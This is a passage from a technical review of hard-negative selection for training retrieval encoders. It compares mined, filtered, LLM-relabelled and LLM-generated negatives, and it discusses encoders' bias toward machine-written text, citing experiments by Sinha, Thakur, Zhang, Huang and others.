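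## The case for real passages, selected and checked

The main argument for mined negatives is that they come from the same distribution as the texts the encoder will have to rank. When training lowers the score of a real passage that ranked too high, it corrects an error that users would see.

A second argument is that a strong language model is better used to check mined passages than to write negatives. To write a negative, the model has to get the topic, flaw, length and style right at once, whereas to check a mined passage it only has to decide whether the passage answers the query. The passage also stays as its author wrote it. Checking can also find unlabelled relevant passages, which gives the encoder new positives as well as cleaner negatives.

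The first argument is strongest when developers mine negatives from the collection that the encoder will later search. But developers train many encoders on MS MARCO and then use them to search company email or legal documents. In those cases, the web passages come from outside the target collection, as synthetic ones do, though at least somebody wrote them for a reader.

### Three versions of one comparison

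Sinha's *Don't Retrieve, Generate* compares generated and mined negatives directly, and its conclusion has changed twice. The first version, from April 2025, found no difference between them. The second found that generated negatives did better than BM25 negatives. The May 2026 version finds that generated negatives do much worse than mined ones.

In the first pipeline, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote queries for 7,250 abstracts and wrote each hard negative from the query alone. In the other two, a model on Sinha's own hardware wrote the queries, and either BM25 or a cross-encoder chose the negatives from the collection. Each of the two averages Sinha reported, 0.441 and 0.495, was the same for all three kinds of negative.

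This result can't distinguish between the methods because the encoders were barely trained. Each run lasted 25 steps and took less than a minute. If the batch size was 32, as Sinha reports for the memory measurements, each run used 800 examples, or about a ninth of the data. One of the starting models, GTE-Base, had already been trained for retrieval on other data. Its scores rose over the 25 steps, but equally with every kind of negative, so the rise probably came from something other than the negatives, such as training on scientific abstracts.

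Sinha also trained GTE-Base for about 250 steps. Average nDCG@10 levelled off or fell slightly after the early gain, again for all three methods, and Sinha took this as further evidence that they are equivalent. But the curves would look the same if the encoder had nothing left to learn from this data, whatever the negatives. A run with random negatives would have helped tell these explanations apart. If its results had matched the other three, that would have shown that the choice of negative made no difference in this set-up. Even if the three methods had differed, the cause would have been unclear, because the queries came from different models.

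One printed example shows how the generated and mined negatives differ. The query is for the physics of solar, supernova and atmospheric neutrinos, and the positive is the abstract of a lecture series on those subjects. Gemini's negative describes accelerator experiments, which are close to the topic but don't match the query. BM25 picked a review of solar neutrino physics, and the cross-encoder picked lectures that include the detection of supernova neutrinos. A physicist who typed that query might well want either, so both mined texts could be false negatives. Gemini's text was the better negative here, but the scores didn't reflect this advantage.

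The 2026 version is a much more sensitive test because it starts from DistilBERT, a small general language model that has no retrieval training and so has more to learn from its negatives. Sinha trained it on 10,000 MS MARCO examples and tested it on ten BEIR datasets. The average score was 0.359 with BM25 negatives, 0.366 with negatives from a cross-encoder and 0.292 with generated ones, nearly a fifth below BM25.

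Mined negatives did better even though false negatives are common in MS MARCO. In SyNeg, too, generated negatives did worse than mined ones when the encoder trained on them alone. But 10,000 examples is a small training set, and the gap may be smaller for a developer who starts from a strong encoder. The 2026 figures are good evidence against replacing mined negatives with generated ones, but weaker evidence against adding a few generated negatives to a mined set.

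### Generator size

Weak generators may not explain the 2026 result. Sinha used four models with between 4 and 30 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Phi-4 families, and reports that larger generators did not reliably write better negatives. For example, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 beat the 30-billion-parameter model.

The results table gives reason to doubt this, because the row for Phi-4 alone repeats values from the row for Sinha's combination of Phi-4 and BM25 negatives. Two different training sets are very unlikely to produce matching scores, so one row is probably a copying error. If the repeated values belong to the combination, the table doesn't show how Phi-4 did by itself, or whether it beat the larger model. The main finding looks safer, since Sinha reports that generated negatives consistently did worse than mined ones.

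Even with a correct table, the comparison would not isolate the effect of size, because the models come from different families. Qwen3's 30-billion-parameter model also activates only about three billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word), so it does less computation per token than Phi-4. The two Llama models in *Understanding the Influence of Synthetic Data for Text Embedders* give a better comparison, although they wrote more than just the negatives. The larger model's data were only slightly better. A larger generator may therefore help slightly, but probably not enough to close a gap like the one Sinha found.

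### Filtering by the positive's score

To clean up mined negatives for NV-Retriever, Moreira and colleagues discarded any candidate that scored above 95% of the positive's score. This filter takes the least compute of any cleaning method because it uses only the similarity scores that the miner has already computed.

Suppose the labelled positive for the kilohertz query scores 0.80, which puts the cutoff at 0.76. The following scores are invented for illustration:

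- A passage at 0.83 explains that kilo means a thousand and mega a million. The filter removes it, correctly, because it answers the question.
- A passage at 0.78 mentions AM and FM frequencies without giving the conversion. The filter removes it too, although it is an excellent hard negative.
- A passage at 0.75 is about processor speeds in megahertz and gigahertz. The filter keeps it, correctly.
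- A passage at 0.70 is a long table of metric prefixes from which a reader could work out the answer. The filter keeps it, and it becomes a false negative.

The cutoff varies by query. If the positive for another query scores only 0.50, the filter discards everything that scores above 0.475. A fixed cutoff of 0.76 would remove nothing for that query, even if several unlabelled passages answered it better than the labelled one.

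The right percentage also depends on the encoder, because some encoders give most pairs similarity scores within a narrow range. When Pan and colleagues checked their generated negatives, even the easiest averaged 0.79. If the positive scored 0.90, a 95% cutoff would be 0.855, and the filter would discard a typical negative from their hardest level, which scored 0.88.

Thakur and colleagues object that the method assumes false negatives always score above 95% of the positive's score, whereas examples vary. The AM/FM passage and the table of prefixes show the resulting errors. The gain that Moreira and colleagues measured suggests that the filter does more good than harm on average. But it discards some of the closest near misses, the kind of text that developers ask generators to write.

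### Relabelling with a language model

In principle, a language model that reads the passages can keep the AM/FM passage and catch the table of prefixes. Thakur and colleagues did this at scale in two stages. GPT-4o-mini first compared up to 25 negatives per query with the labelled positive and flagged any that looked relevant. GPT-4o, which cost about eight times as much per word of input, then rechecked only the flagged examples.

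| Training set | Examples | Flagged by GPT-4o-mini | Confirmed by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 485,823 | 391,965 | 326,301 |
| HotpotQA | 84,516 | 11,268 | 4,756 |
| Natural Questions | 58,568 | 32,184 | 19,199 |
| FEVER (claims to check) | 29,096 | 7,764 | 3,577 |
| SciDocsRR (scientific papers) | 12,655 | 2,068 | 351 |
| FiQA | 5,500 | 3,632 | 1,833 |

The second stage rejected the largest share of flags on the specialised data. GPT-4o confirmed 83% of the flags on MS MARCO but only 17% on SciDocsRR, so a developer who relied on the cheaper judge alone would have relabelled many scientific papers wrongly. In total, GPT-4o confirmed at least one false negative in about 356,000 examples, roughly half of the training data.

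Thakur and colleagues then tried three remedies: discarding each affected example, deleting only its false negatives, or relabelling them as positives. When relabelling, they dropped examples with more than seven false negatives, because such queries tend to be ambiguous. The table shows nDCG@10, multiplied by 100, for E5-base, an encoder with 110 million parameters. AIR-Bench is a benchmark generated by language models.

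| Treatment of false negatives | All 16 BEIR datasets | 7 BEIR datasets not in training | AIR-Bench (5 fields) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them in | 50.8 | 42.5 | 36.8 |
| Discard the whole example | 50.6 | 42.3 | 36.4 |
| Delete only the false negatives | 51.1 | 43.1 | 37.4 |
| Relabel them as positives | 51.5 | 44.5 | 38.6 |

Deleting the false negatives gained only 0.3 points on BEIR, while relabelling them as positives gained 0.7. With Qwen2.5-7B, a much larger model, deletion lowered the BEIR average by 0.2 points and relabelling raised it by 1.4. Much of the benefit seems to come from the extra positives rather than from removing bad negatives. This strengthens the case for using a language model as a judge, since neither a score filter nor a generator of negatives adds positives.

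Deletion produced only a small gain, while Moreira and colleagues gained 4.5 points from their filter. The amount of noise may explain the difference. Moreira and colleagues used four negatives per question, and without the filter, one or two of them were typically false. Thakur and colleagues had many more negatives per query, and 58% of the examples with false negatives contained just one. A single false negative does less damage among 25 negatives than among four.

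Relabelling raised E5-base's average score by 2.0 points on the seven datasets outside the training mix. (The paper's text gives 3.2, but the averages in its table differ by 2.0.) About 40% of this gain came from Robust04, a collection of news articles, where the score rose from 44.2 to 49.7. On TREC-COVID, a collection of COVID-19 literature, it rose from 78.3 to 80.9. Both datasets have many relevant documents per query, so an encoder that has seen several positives for one query may be better prepared for them.

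Scores fell slightly on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and FEVER, and by 2.4 points on ClimateFEVER. One possible reason is that the test labels are sparse too, so an encoder loses credit when it ranks a relevant but unlabelled passage first. Another is that GPT-4o relabelled some passages wrongly, which is likely given its modest agreement with human assessors.

The same work shows that selection can start with whole datasets and can improve retrieval without any new text. Thakur and colleagues retrained E5-base repeatedly, leaving out one training dataset each time. Dropping ELI5, a set of questions from a Reddit forum, raised the BEIR average from 51.9 to 52.5. Cutting the training collection from 1.6 million examples to 680,000 raised it to 52.9.

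Small models may also be able to do the judging. In *Augmented Relevance Datasets with Fine-Tuned Small LLMs* (2025), fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models rescored the hard negatives in a search dataset on a five-level scale. They rated 10% as relevant, 85% as easy negatives and only 5% as hard negatives. Training on the new scores improved nDCG, mostly near the top of the ranking. If the ratings are right, false negatives were a smaller problem in this dataset than a shortage of hard negatives, which is an argument for generating them.

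### Gecko and the choice of positives

Google's Gecko (2024) was an early example of using a language model to select real passages as both the positive and the hard negative in a triplet. If a neighbouring passage ranks higher for a query than the passage the query was written from, the neighbour replaces it as the positive. This matters because a query is often more general than its source passage. For instance, a query about how vaccines work, written from a page on one flu vaccine, may match an introduction to immunology better. Without the replacement step, that introduction could be used as a hard negative.

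Outsiders can't tell how much this relabelling contributed to Gecko's retrieval score because, as Thakur and colleagues note, Gecko's developers published neither an analysis of the relabelling nor the training data. Selection and generation can also be combined. According to Wischounig and colleagues, the developers of a later leading encoder used a language model to filter mined negatives and also trained on fully generated triplets.

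### Checked negatives in private collections

Company messages and internal documents are a useful test for mining, because the collections are small and public training data seldom resembles them. *CustomIR* (Paull, 2025) adapted encoders to 10,077 Enron emails and to 1,678 Slack messages from Paull's own firm. GPT-4o wrote queries for the real texts in several styles, such as keyword searches and open-ended questions. BM25 then mined 25 negatives per query from the emails and 10 from the Slack messages, and a language model removed any relevant ones.

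The model classified 31.7% of the mined emails and 19.7% of the mined Slack messages as relevant. To test whether removing these texts helped, Paull trained a Qwen3 encoder with 0.6 billion parameters on checked and unchecked negatives. Recall@100 is the share of relevant texts that appear in the top 100 results, and all scores are multiplied by 100.

| Training | Enron nDCG@10 | Enron recall@100 | Slack nDCG@10 | Slack recall@100 |
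|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8 | 79.5 | 68.5 | 88.9 |
| Unchecked BM25 negatives | 65.2 | 77.6 | 71.7 | 89.9 |
| Checked BM25 negatives | 66.0 | 79.9 | 71.1 | 92.0 |

Checking helped on Enron, where unchecked negatives had lowered recall@100 by 1.9 points. On Slack, checking raised recall but lowered nDCG@10 by 0.5 points, so the better ranking there came from the generated queries and ordinary BM25 negatives. Paull calls checking essential, but the Slack result doesn't support that.

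The loss function may have hidden some of the benefit. It ignores any negative that scores more than 0.1 above the positive, so it already drops the most obvious false negatives. This filter is much looser than the one in NV-Retriever. With a positive at 0.80, it drops negatives above 0.90, while NV-Retriever's drops those above 0.76. The test also favours the method, because its queries come from the same generator as the training queries. Better scores on them may not mean better results for employees, who search in their own words.

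Oracle's researchers relied on distances between texts instead of a judge. Meghwani, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Hard Negative Mining for Domain-Specific Retrieval in Enterprise Systems*, worked with 36,871 documents about cloud services. They joined the vectors from six encoders into one long vector, compressed it, and accepted a document *D* as a hard negative for query *Q* with positive *P* only if it met two conditions:

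$$d(Q,D)<d(Q,P)\quad\text{and}\quad d(Q,D)<d(P,D)$$

Here *d* is cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity). The first condition requires the negative to be closer to the query than the positive is. The second requires the negative to be closer to the query than to the positive, which excludes near copies of the positive. For a query about deploying MySQL on Oracle's cloud, a good negative would be a guide to deploying MySQL on a company's own servers.

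The first condition selects only documents that the NV-Retriever filter discards. If the positive's similarity to the query is 0.80, Moreira and colleagues keep only candidates at or below 0.76, while Meghwani and colleagues keep only those above 0.80. The second condition offers limited protection against false negatives, since a document that answers the query differently from the positive can pass it.

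The method nevertheless did well on Oracle's data. After training on 1,000 queries, Oracle's cross-encoder reached an MRR@10 of 0.64, compared with 0.45 before training, 0.51 with positives alone, 0.54 with BM25 negatives and 0.57 with the best rival method. Encoders also improved. NV-Embed-v2's MRR@3, which counts only the top three results, rose from 0.38 to 0.44, compared with 0.41 for the rival method. Documents that outranked the positive may have been mostly real errors in this collection, whereas in MS MARCO they are often unlabelled answers. Developers choosing between the two rules should therefore read a sample of the passages that score above their positives.

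### When the right passage does not exist

Developers who generate negatives can reply that filters and judges only work with passages that already exist. This limitation matters most when cleaning leaves no near misses in the collection. In the earlier InfoNCE example, a hard negative at 0.75 gave a loss of about 0.31. If the closest remaining passage scores 0.50 instead, the loss is about 0.002 and the encoder learns almost nothing from it. Developers can check for this before generating anything by measuring how far the highest-scoring remaining negative falls below the positive for each query.

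The number of negatives that survive checking is less informative, because it doesn't measure how hard they are. Even among 1,678 Slack messages, Paull's checking step left about eight negatives per query, but eight messages about unrelated projects would teach the encoder very little. Oracle's method finds no hard negative for some queries, and this may be because the encoders already ranked the right document first, leaving no error to correct. The method's first condition fails whenever the positive is the closest document to the query, so finding no hard negative does not necessarily mean that the corpus lacks suitable passages.

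Missing passages also matter when the collection will change. A software company may have a manual for only one version of its product today and for three versions next year. Its encoder will then have to tell them apart, and mining today's collection can't train it to do that. A generator could write plausible manuals for the other versions, although the company might do as well by mining the manuals of similar products.

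*Beyond Contrastive Learning* (2025) offers some evidence that synthetic documents can be enough to train an encoder. A language model wrote documents at several levels of relevance for each query. An encoder trained only on these documents, to rank them by relevance, did better than one trained with standard InfoNCE. However, the method changes the training objective as well as the data, so the improvement may come from the graded levels, which a judge could also assign to real passages.

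Not needing access to the collection is a weaker reason to generate negatives. Sinha's original motive was that mining requires the full collection and a search index, which can take a lot of computation to build. But anyone who deploys an encoder has to index the collection anyway, and in Sinha's first experiment the mining pipelines took about 30 minutes to prepare their data, compared with 10 for generation. The argument still applies to a company that sells an encoder to clients whose documents it isn't allowed to see. It can't mine those documents, so it has to choose between public passages and invented ones, and neither comes from the collections its clients will search.

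## Whether encoders learn relevance or the marks of machine-written text

When only the negatives are machine-written, an encoder can lower its InfoNCE loss as much by detecting machine-written text as by judging relevance, and detection may be much easier.

A small calculation shows how authorship could affect the score. Suppose all query vectors have a component of 0.3 along some shared direction, and the encoder gives human-written texts a component of +0.2 along it and machine-written texts −0.2. For every query, this adds 0.06 to the similarity of human texts and subtracts 0.06 from that of machine texts. In the earlier example, a positive at 0.80 and a hard negative at 0.75 gave a loss of about 0.31. If the positive is human-written and the negative machine-written, their similarities become 0.86 and 0.69, and the loss falls to 0.03 even though the encoder has learned nothing about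 the query. When it searches a collection of human texts, every text gains the same 0.06, so the ranking does not change.

In *When Hard Negatives Hurt*, Zhang and colleagues define this shortcut as mutual information between a negative's source *Z* (mined or generated) and its similarity *s* to the query:

$$I(Z;s)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid s)$$

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With 15 mined negatives and three generated ones per query, the source of a randomly chosen negative has an entropy of 0.65 bits. Mutual information ranges from zero, if the similarity provides no information about the source, to 0.65 bits, if the similarity always identifies it.

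A positive value could arise because generated negatives are closer to the query in meaning, so it doesn't prove that the encoder has learned a shortcut. An existing encoder that had not trained on these negatives gave generated ones an average similarity to the query of 0.631, compared with 0.529 for mined ones. Similarity therefore already gave some indication of whether a negative was generated or mined. How the scores change during training matters more.

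### Signs of the shortcut

Zhang and colleagues took 2,000 queries from a Chinese translation of MS MARCO. Each had one positive, 15 negatives mined with BM25 and three negatives generated with the SyNeg prompt. They encoded all the texts and clustered the vectors. About 24% of the generated negatives fell into clusters that contained only generated negatives, whereas queries, positives and mined negatives formed no clusters of their own.

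The isolated negatives tended to be vague. A language model labelled 88.8% of them as generic, encyclopaedia-like content, compared with 63.8% of the generated negatives that clustered with other texts. The clustered negatives more often had a specific flaw, such as the wrong person or date.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the isolation to chance in the generation process rather than to the queries, because the affected queries varied across three runs. Of the 2,000 queries, 1,085 had isolated negatives in at least one run and 281 had them in all three. If the query made no difference, only about 24 would be expected to have them in all three. Some queries therefore seem to produce generic negatives repeatedly. A developer could identify these queries with a few trial runs and rely on mined negatives for them.

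Zhang and colleagues next tracked the negatives through training by fine-tuning Qwen3-0.6B, a small general language model, on the mixture. In the table, "weight" is a negative's share of the InfoNCE denominator, and a gradient is the direction in which a text pushes the encoder's parameters.

| Checkpoint | Weight of one generated negative | Weight relative to a mined negative | Gradient size relative to a mined negative | Cosine with the positive's gradient |
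|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.058 | 1.34 | not reported | not reported |
| 10 | 0.047 | 1.10 | 0.91 | −0.73 |
| 30 | 0.005 | 0.25 | 1.22 | −0.53 |
| 80 | 0.00004 | 0.005 | 1.42 | −0.24 |

At first, a generated negative had more weight than a mined one. By checkpoint 80, the generated negative's weight had fallen about 1,400-fold, while mined negatives stayed hard. This supports the shortcut explanation, because if the encoder were only getting better at judging relevance, the mined negatives should have become easier too.

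The last two columns are the evidence for what Zhang and colleagues call gradient drift. Early in training, the gradients from the positive and the generated negative pointed in nearly opposite directions, as expected when two texts are similar and training raises one's score and lowers the other's. Later the two gradients became less opposed, while the generated negative's gradient grew relative to that of a mined one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that generated negatives keep changing the encoder, but in a direction that separates texts by source rather than by relevance.

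This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the weights. Under InfoNCE, a negative's gradient is proportional to its weight. At checkpoint 80, a generated negative had about 0.5% of a mined negative's weight, so its gradient could be 1.42 times as large only if its score were some 300 times more sensitive to changes in the encoder. It seems more likely that the reported gradient sizes leave out the weight. If so, the late gradients barely move the encoder despite their reported size, and any damage must happen earlier, while the weights are still substantial. The weaker opposition between gradients is also ambiguous, because it could appear whenever an encoder learns to tell two texts apart, whatever features it uses to do so.

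The timing of the collapse is also uncertain. In a later comparison, Zhang and colleagues report a relative weight of 0.008 at checkpoint 10 for the same kind of mixture, not 1.10. Both measurements show the weight collapsing, so the collapse is better supported than its timing.

The collapse may also settle whether generated negatives are too hard, as Li and colleagues thought, or too easy, since they start out harder than mined ones and become easy once the encoder can recognise them.

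### Violating one requirement at a time

Zhang and colleagues propose a repair called CausalNeg, which changes both the negatives and the loss. To write better negatives, they treat relevance as a list of requirements *r₁* to *r_K* that a document must meet:

$$\text{Rel}(q,d)=1\iff \phi_1(d,r_1)=\dots=\phi_K(d,r_K)=1$$

Here φ is 1 if the document meets the requirement and 0 if it doesn't. The ideal hard negative fails exactly one requirement, so it stays close to the query and the developer knows why it is wrong.

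For the query "When did the Severn Bridge open?", a relevant passage has to be about the Severn Bridge and state when it opened. A generator can violate a requirement in three main ways:

- It can swap the entity, for example by giving the opening date of the Humber Bridge.
- It can drift to a neighbouring need, such as when construction of the Severn Bridge began.
- It can break a condition in the query. If a query asks about 2019, the passage can describe 2017.

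The pipeline makes two calls to a language model for each query. The first splits the query's information need into four to eight requirements, marks the critical ones and proposes two or three ways to violate each. The second writes one negative per proposal. Its prompt instructs the model not to answer the query, even wrongly or partially, which excludes texts like the kalium example. Neither call checks that the finished text violates only one requirement.

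The second prompt also includes the top three mined negatives, with instructions to rewrite one of them if possible, keeping its style and noise, and to write from scratch only if none fits. Many of CausalNeg's "generated" negatives may therefore be edited human passages, which could explain much of why they blend in better. The share in isolated clusters fell from 24% to 3%, and the average similarity to the query fell from 0.631 to 0.516, close to the 0.529 of mined negatives. The reasoning about requirements may also have helped, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test it separately from the rewriting.

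### The entropy and balance terms

The second part of CausalNeg adds two terms to the loss to stop the encoder from pushing generated negatives away as a group. It first turns the similarities of all the negatives for a query into probabilities, with a temperature τₑ of 0.1:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{s(q,d_i)/\tau_e}}{\sum_j e^{s(q,d_j)/\tau_e}}$$

The entropy term *H* uses only the generated negatives, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to 1 (written *p̃*). The balance term *B* compares their total probability with their share of the negatives:

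$$H=-\sum_{\text{gen}}\tilde p_i\log\tilde p_i,\qquad B=\Big(\sum_{\text{gen}}p_i-\frac{N_{\text{gen}}}{N_{\text{gen}}+N_{\text{mined}}}\Big)^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}}+\lambda(-H+B)$$

The gradients of the extra terms flow only through the vectors of the generated negatives, so they don't directly move the vectors of the query or the mined negatives. But the same network produces all the vectors, so updating its parameters can still move those too.

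Three of the 18 negatives are generated, so the target share is 16.7%. The table shows three invented cases in which all 15 mined negatives have a similarity of 0.55.

| Similarities of the three generated negatives | Their total probability | *B* | *H* | *−H + B* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | 16.7% | 0 | 1.10 | −1.10 |
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 | 6.9% | 0.010 | 1.10 | −1.09 |
| 0.65, 0.55, 0.45 | 21.4% | 0.002 | 0.83 | −0.83 |

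Training is meant to minimise the value in the last column, so it favours the first row, where all three generated negatives have the same similarity. *H* measures how evenly probability is divided among the texts and is highest when their similarities are equal, so the formula pulls the generated negatives together. This contradicts Zhang and colleagues' explanation that maximising entropy spreads the generated negatives across the range of similarities and so hides their source.

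The balance term works against the shortcut, but only weakly. If the encoder reduced the total probability of the three generated negatives to zero, *B* would be 0.028, which adds less than 0.003 to the loss when λ is 0.1. The extra terms may still help training, perhaps by stopping the encoder from learning to reject one generated negative long before the others, but the mutual-information argument doesn't explain why they would.

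### Gains from the repair

Zhang and colleagues trained separate encoders on about 10,000 queries from each of four datasets. The table gives nDCG@10, multiplied by 100.

| Negatives | MS MARCO (Chinese) | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 random | 66.48 | 54.49 | 76.70 | 53.56 | 62.81 |
| 15 mined | 68.82 | 55.88 | 77.15 | 56.75 | 64.65 |
| 15 mined, 3 from the SyNeg prompt | 69.31 | 55.39 | 74.33 | 53.16 | 63.05 |
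| CausalNeg (15 mined, 3 generated) | 71.78 | 57.23 | 78.17 | 59.02 | 66.55 |
| SyNeg prompt only | 0.00 | 6.82 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 1.71 |
| CausalNeg's prompts only | 34.58 | 11.17 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 11.45 |

The ordinary mixture scored 1.6 points lower on average than mined negatives alone, while CausalNeg scored 1.9 points higher. CausalNeg's gain is consistent across the four datasets, but the mined baseline is weak. Its negatives are the top 15 BM25 results after removing labelled positives, with no filter for false negatives. Random negatives gave a higher average recall@10 than mined ones (72.7 against 71.7), as would be expected if some of the mined negatives were relevant. A developer with a good filter for false negatives might gain as much from mined passages alone.

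The ablation covers only TriviaQA, where the ordinary mixture did the most damage:

| Training on TriviaQA | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary mixture | 53.16 |
| Mined negatives only | 56.75 |
| Ordinary generated negatives with the extra loss terms | 57.11 |
| CausalNeg's negatives without the extra terms | 57.61 |
| Both changes | 59.02 |

Either change alone raised the score by about four points over the ordinary mixture, but by less than one point over mined negatives. Each change mostly undid harm that the generated negatives had caused. Only the two changes together clearly beat training without generated negatives.

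The extra terms also depend on their settings. Without them, CausalNeg's negatives scored 57.61. With them, the score was 57.92 at a λ of 0.01, 59.02 at 0.1 and 57.69 at 0.2. Zhang and colleagues chose the settings from this same analysis, so the 1.4-point gain from the extra terms is probably somewhat optimistic. (Their list of training settings gives λ as 0.05, while the text gives 0.1.)

More negatives seemed to help. Using ten generated negatives per query, still with 15 mined ones, brought the TriviaQA score to 60.65. Adding three generated negatives to only a tenth of the queries gave a 0.88-point gain over mining alone. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one small base model and that another generator or prompt may leave different marks.

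### Why training on generated negatives alone can fail completely

With negatives from the SyNeg prompt alone, three of the four encoders scored 0.02 or less. Li and colleagues, who first used that prompt, saw only moderate losses, and Sinha's *Don't Retrieve, Generate* found a large gap but no collapse. Differences in the training set-ups can explain why the results vary.

| | Starting model | Real passages from other queries as negatives | Length of training |
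|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B, a general language model | None in the loss as written | Up to 10 epochs, learning rate 0.00005 |
| Li and colleagues | BGE-large, already a strong encoder | Few, if any (batches of four) | 5 epochs, learning rate 0.00001 |
| Sinha | DistilBERT, a general language model | 15 per query (batches of 16) | 1 epoch |

Random ranking scores about zero. If one of 100,000 documents is relevant, a random order gives an expected nDCG@10 of about 0.005 on the 100-point scale. An encoder that learned only to separate human from machine writing would rank this badly, because humans wrote every document in the test collection.

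Sinha used in-batch negatives, all written by people. Recognising machine-written text doesn't help the encoder rule these out, so it has to learn some relevance. Zhang and colleagues define their loss over each query's own negatives only. When those are all generated, the encoder can tell them from the positive by style alone.

Li and colleagues instead started with an encoder that could already rank documents, and fine-tuned it at a learning rate a fifth as high. The encoder could therefore keep much of its earlier ability even if style gave it an easy way to reduce the loss.

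The starting model can't be the whole explanation, because DistilBERT had no retrieval training either. Qwen3-0.6B was also able to learn from this little data, since it averaged 62.81 with random human negatives. In-batch negatives are therefore the most likely reason that Zhang and colleagues' results differ from Sinha's, though Sinha also trained for only one epoch, which gave the model less time to learn the shortcut. Repeating the failed runs with in-batch negatives would test this explanation. If it is right, scores should rise close to those with random negatives.

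In-batch negatives stop the encoder from relying on style alone, but it can still use style to rule out each generated negative, so the generated ones may still not be useful. Sinha also suggests that the generated texts are so similar to the positives that some may be false negatives. The same training set could have both problems.

### Encoders that prefer machine-written text

Encoders can learn the marks of machine-written text even when their training data contain none. Several studies have found that retrievers rank machine-written passages above human ones with the same meaning, a tendency called source bias. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, trace this bias to how developers choose positives and negatives.

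They used 14 retrieval datasets that contain each passage twice, once as a person wrote it and once as Llama 2 rewrote it. For each ranking, they measured which source held the top five places, giving rank *i* the same weight *wᵢ* as nDCG does:

$$\Delta=\frac{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{human}}w_i-\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{machine}}w_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{5}w_i}$$

The result is 1 if people wrote all five passages, −1 if a machine did, and 0 if the sources have equal weight.

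Five retrievers trained on relevance labels favoured machine text in all 70 comparisons, though not all the differences were statistically significant. Results were mixed for general-purpose encoders and encoders trained without labels. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned three of the label-free encoders on MS MARCO, which shifted preferences towards machine text in 34 of 42 comparisons. In the other eight, the encoder already favoured machine text and fine-tuning weakened the preference. After fine-tuning, the encoders favoured machine text in 38 of the 42 comparisons.

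The proposed explanation is that MS MARCO's positives resemble machine text. Annotators tended to label clear, well-edited passages as relevant, and the rest of the collection is less polished. The positives have lower perplexity than other passages, meaning their wording is more predictable to a language model, and they use slightly rarer words. Llama 2's rewrites differ from human passages in the same two ways. An encoder that learns to favour polished writing on MS MARCO will then favour machine writing too.

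To test this, Huang and colleagues trained the same BERT encoder on MS MARCO with different negatives:

| Negatives | Average preference | nDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|
| In-batch only | −0.023 | 0.475 |
| In-batch and one mined | −0.097 | 0.493 |
| One mined only | −0.109 | 0.487 |
| Mined from other queries' positives | −0.023 | 0.478 |

A preference of −0.109 means machine-written text fills about 55% of the weighted top-five places, compared with 51% at −0.023. In-batch negatives are positives for other queries, so they are about as polished as the positives they are compared with. Mined negatives come from the whole collection and are less polished on average.

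In the last row, BM25 could choose only from passages labelled as relevant to other queries. This separates the effect of mining from the effect of the kind of text it returns. The preference was as weak as with in-batch negatives, so mining itself doesn't seem to cause the bias. But the encoder also lost some of the accuracy gained by mining the whole collection.

Perplexity alone explains little of the bias. Its correlation with retrieval scores was between −0.021 and −0.033, so it accounts for at most about 0.1% of the variation in those scores. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, measured perplexity inside the encoders. When an encoder scored the human and machine versions of a passage differently, it scored the more predictable version higher only about half the time. For the Contriever encoder, the figure was 42% on SciFact.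 The encoders must be using some other cue, or a combination of several.

Xion and Nejdl also report that tuning on MS MARCO makes retrievers favour machine-written text more. Their evidence is weaker than it seems because some of their encoders hardly worked after tuning. For one encoder, nDCG@5 on human-written SciFact passages dropped from 41.1 to 6.3. The encoders that Huang and colleagues tuned still retrieved well.

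#### Conflicting results on Natural Questions

The two teams' results on Natural Questions seem to conflict. Huang and colleagues found an average preference of −0.263 for a retriever trained only on that dataset, the strongest bias among their averages. Xion and Nejdl tuned four encoders on a version of the same dataset, and all four ranked human text higher after tuning. For Contriever, human passages scored 41.7 on nDCG@1 and machine passages 14.6. When it was tuned on Llama 2's rewrites of the documents, human passages scored 22.1 and machine passages 36.7.

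One explanation is that Xion and Nejdl measured familiarity with particular texts more than a general preference for one style. Their training and test questions draw on the same 109,739 documents, so an encoder could learn the exact wording of passages it would later rank and favour whichever version it had trained on. Huang and colleagues tested their retriever on 14 datasets, most of them unrelated to its training, so their result is better evidence about machine text in general.

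### Removing the preference by projection

Huang and colleagues also reduced the bias without retraining. They subtracted the vector of each human passage from the vector of its machine-written version and found that the differences tended to point the same way, even across datasets. The average difference, scaled to length 1, gives a direction *n*. They then removed this direction from every passage vector *v*:

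$$v'=v-\langle v,n\rangle n$$

The angle brackets denote the dot product, which measures how far *v* extends along *n*. In the calculation at the start of this section, the projection would remove both the 0.06 bonus for human text and the 0.06 penalty for machine text.

For each test dataset, Huang and colleagues estimated the direction *n* from 1,100 pairs of passages in the other datasets. Across five retrievers, the projection left 13% to 68% of the original average preference. On five datasets with rewrites by a newer model, Qwen3-32B, it left 24% to 52%, again with *n* estimated from other datasets. A developer can therefore reduce this preference in an existing encoder with one small computation per passage.

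The correction may reduce accuracy, because *n* overlaps with the direction that separates MS MARCO's positives from its negatives. If clear writing is partly a sign of a useful answer, the projection removes that information too. It can also overshoot, as it did on SciFact, where one retriever's preference went from −0.025 to +0.095, so it favoured human text more strongly than it had favoured machine text. One direction also can't describe every rewrite, since some passages move the opposite way when a machine rewrites them.

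Huang and colleagues call relevance training a plausible contributor to source bias rather than its only cause, because changing the negatives also changes how hard they are, how far their topics overlap with the query and how many are false negatives.

### The likely effect of machine-written negatives

The same mechanism suggests an opposite bias when machine-written text appears only among the negatives. This is an inference, and nobody seems to have tested it on text retrieval. Huang and colleagues show that an encoder with unlimited flexibility would minimise InfoNCE by learning this score, up to a constant for each query:

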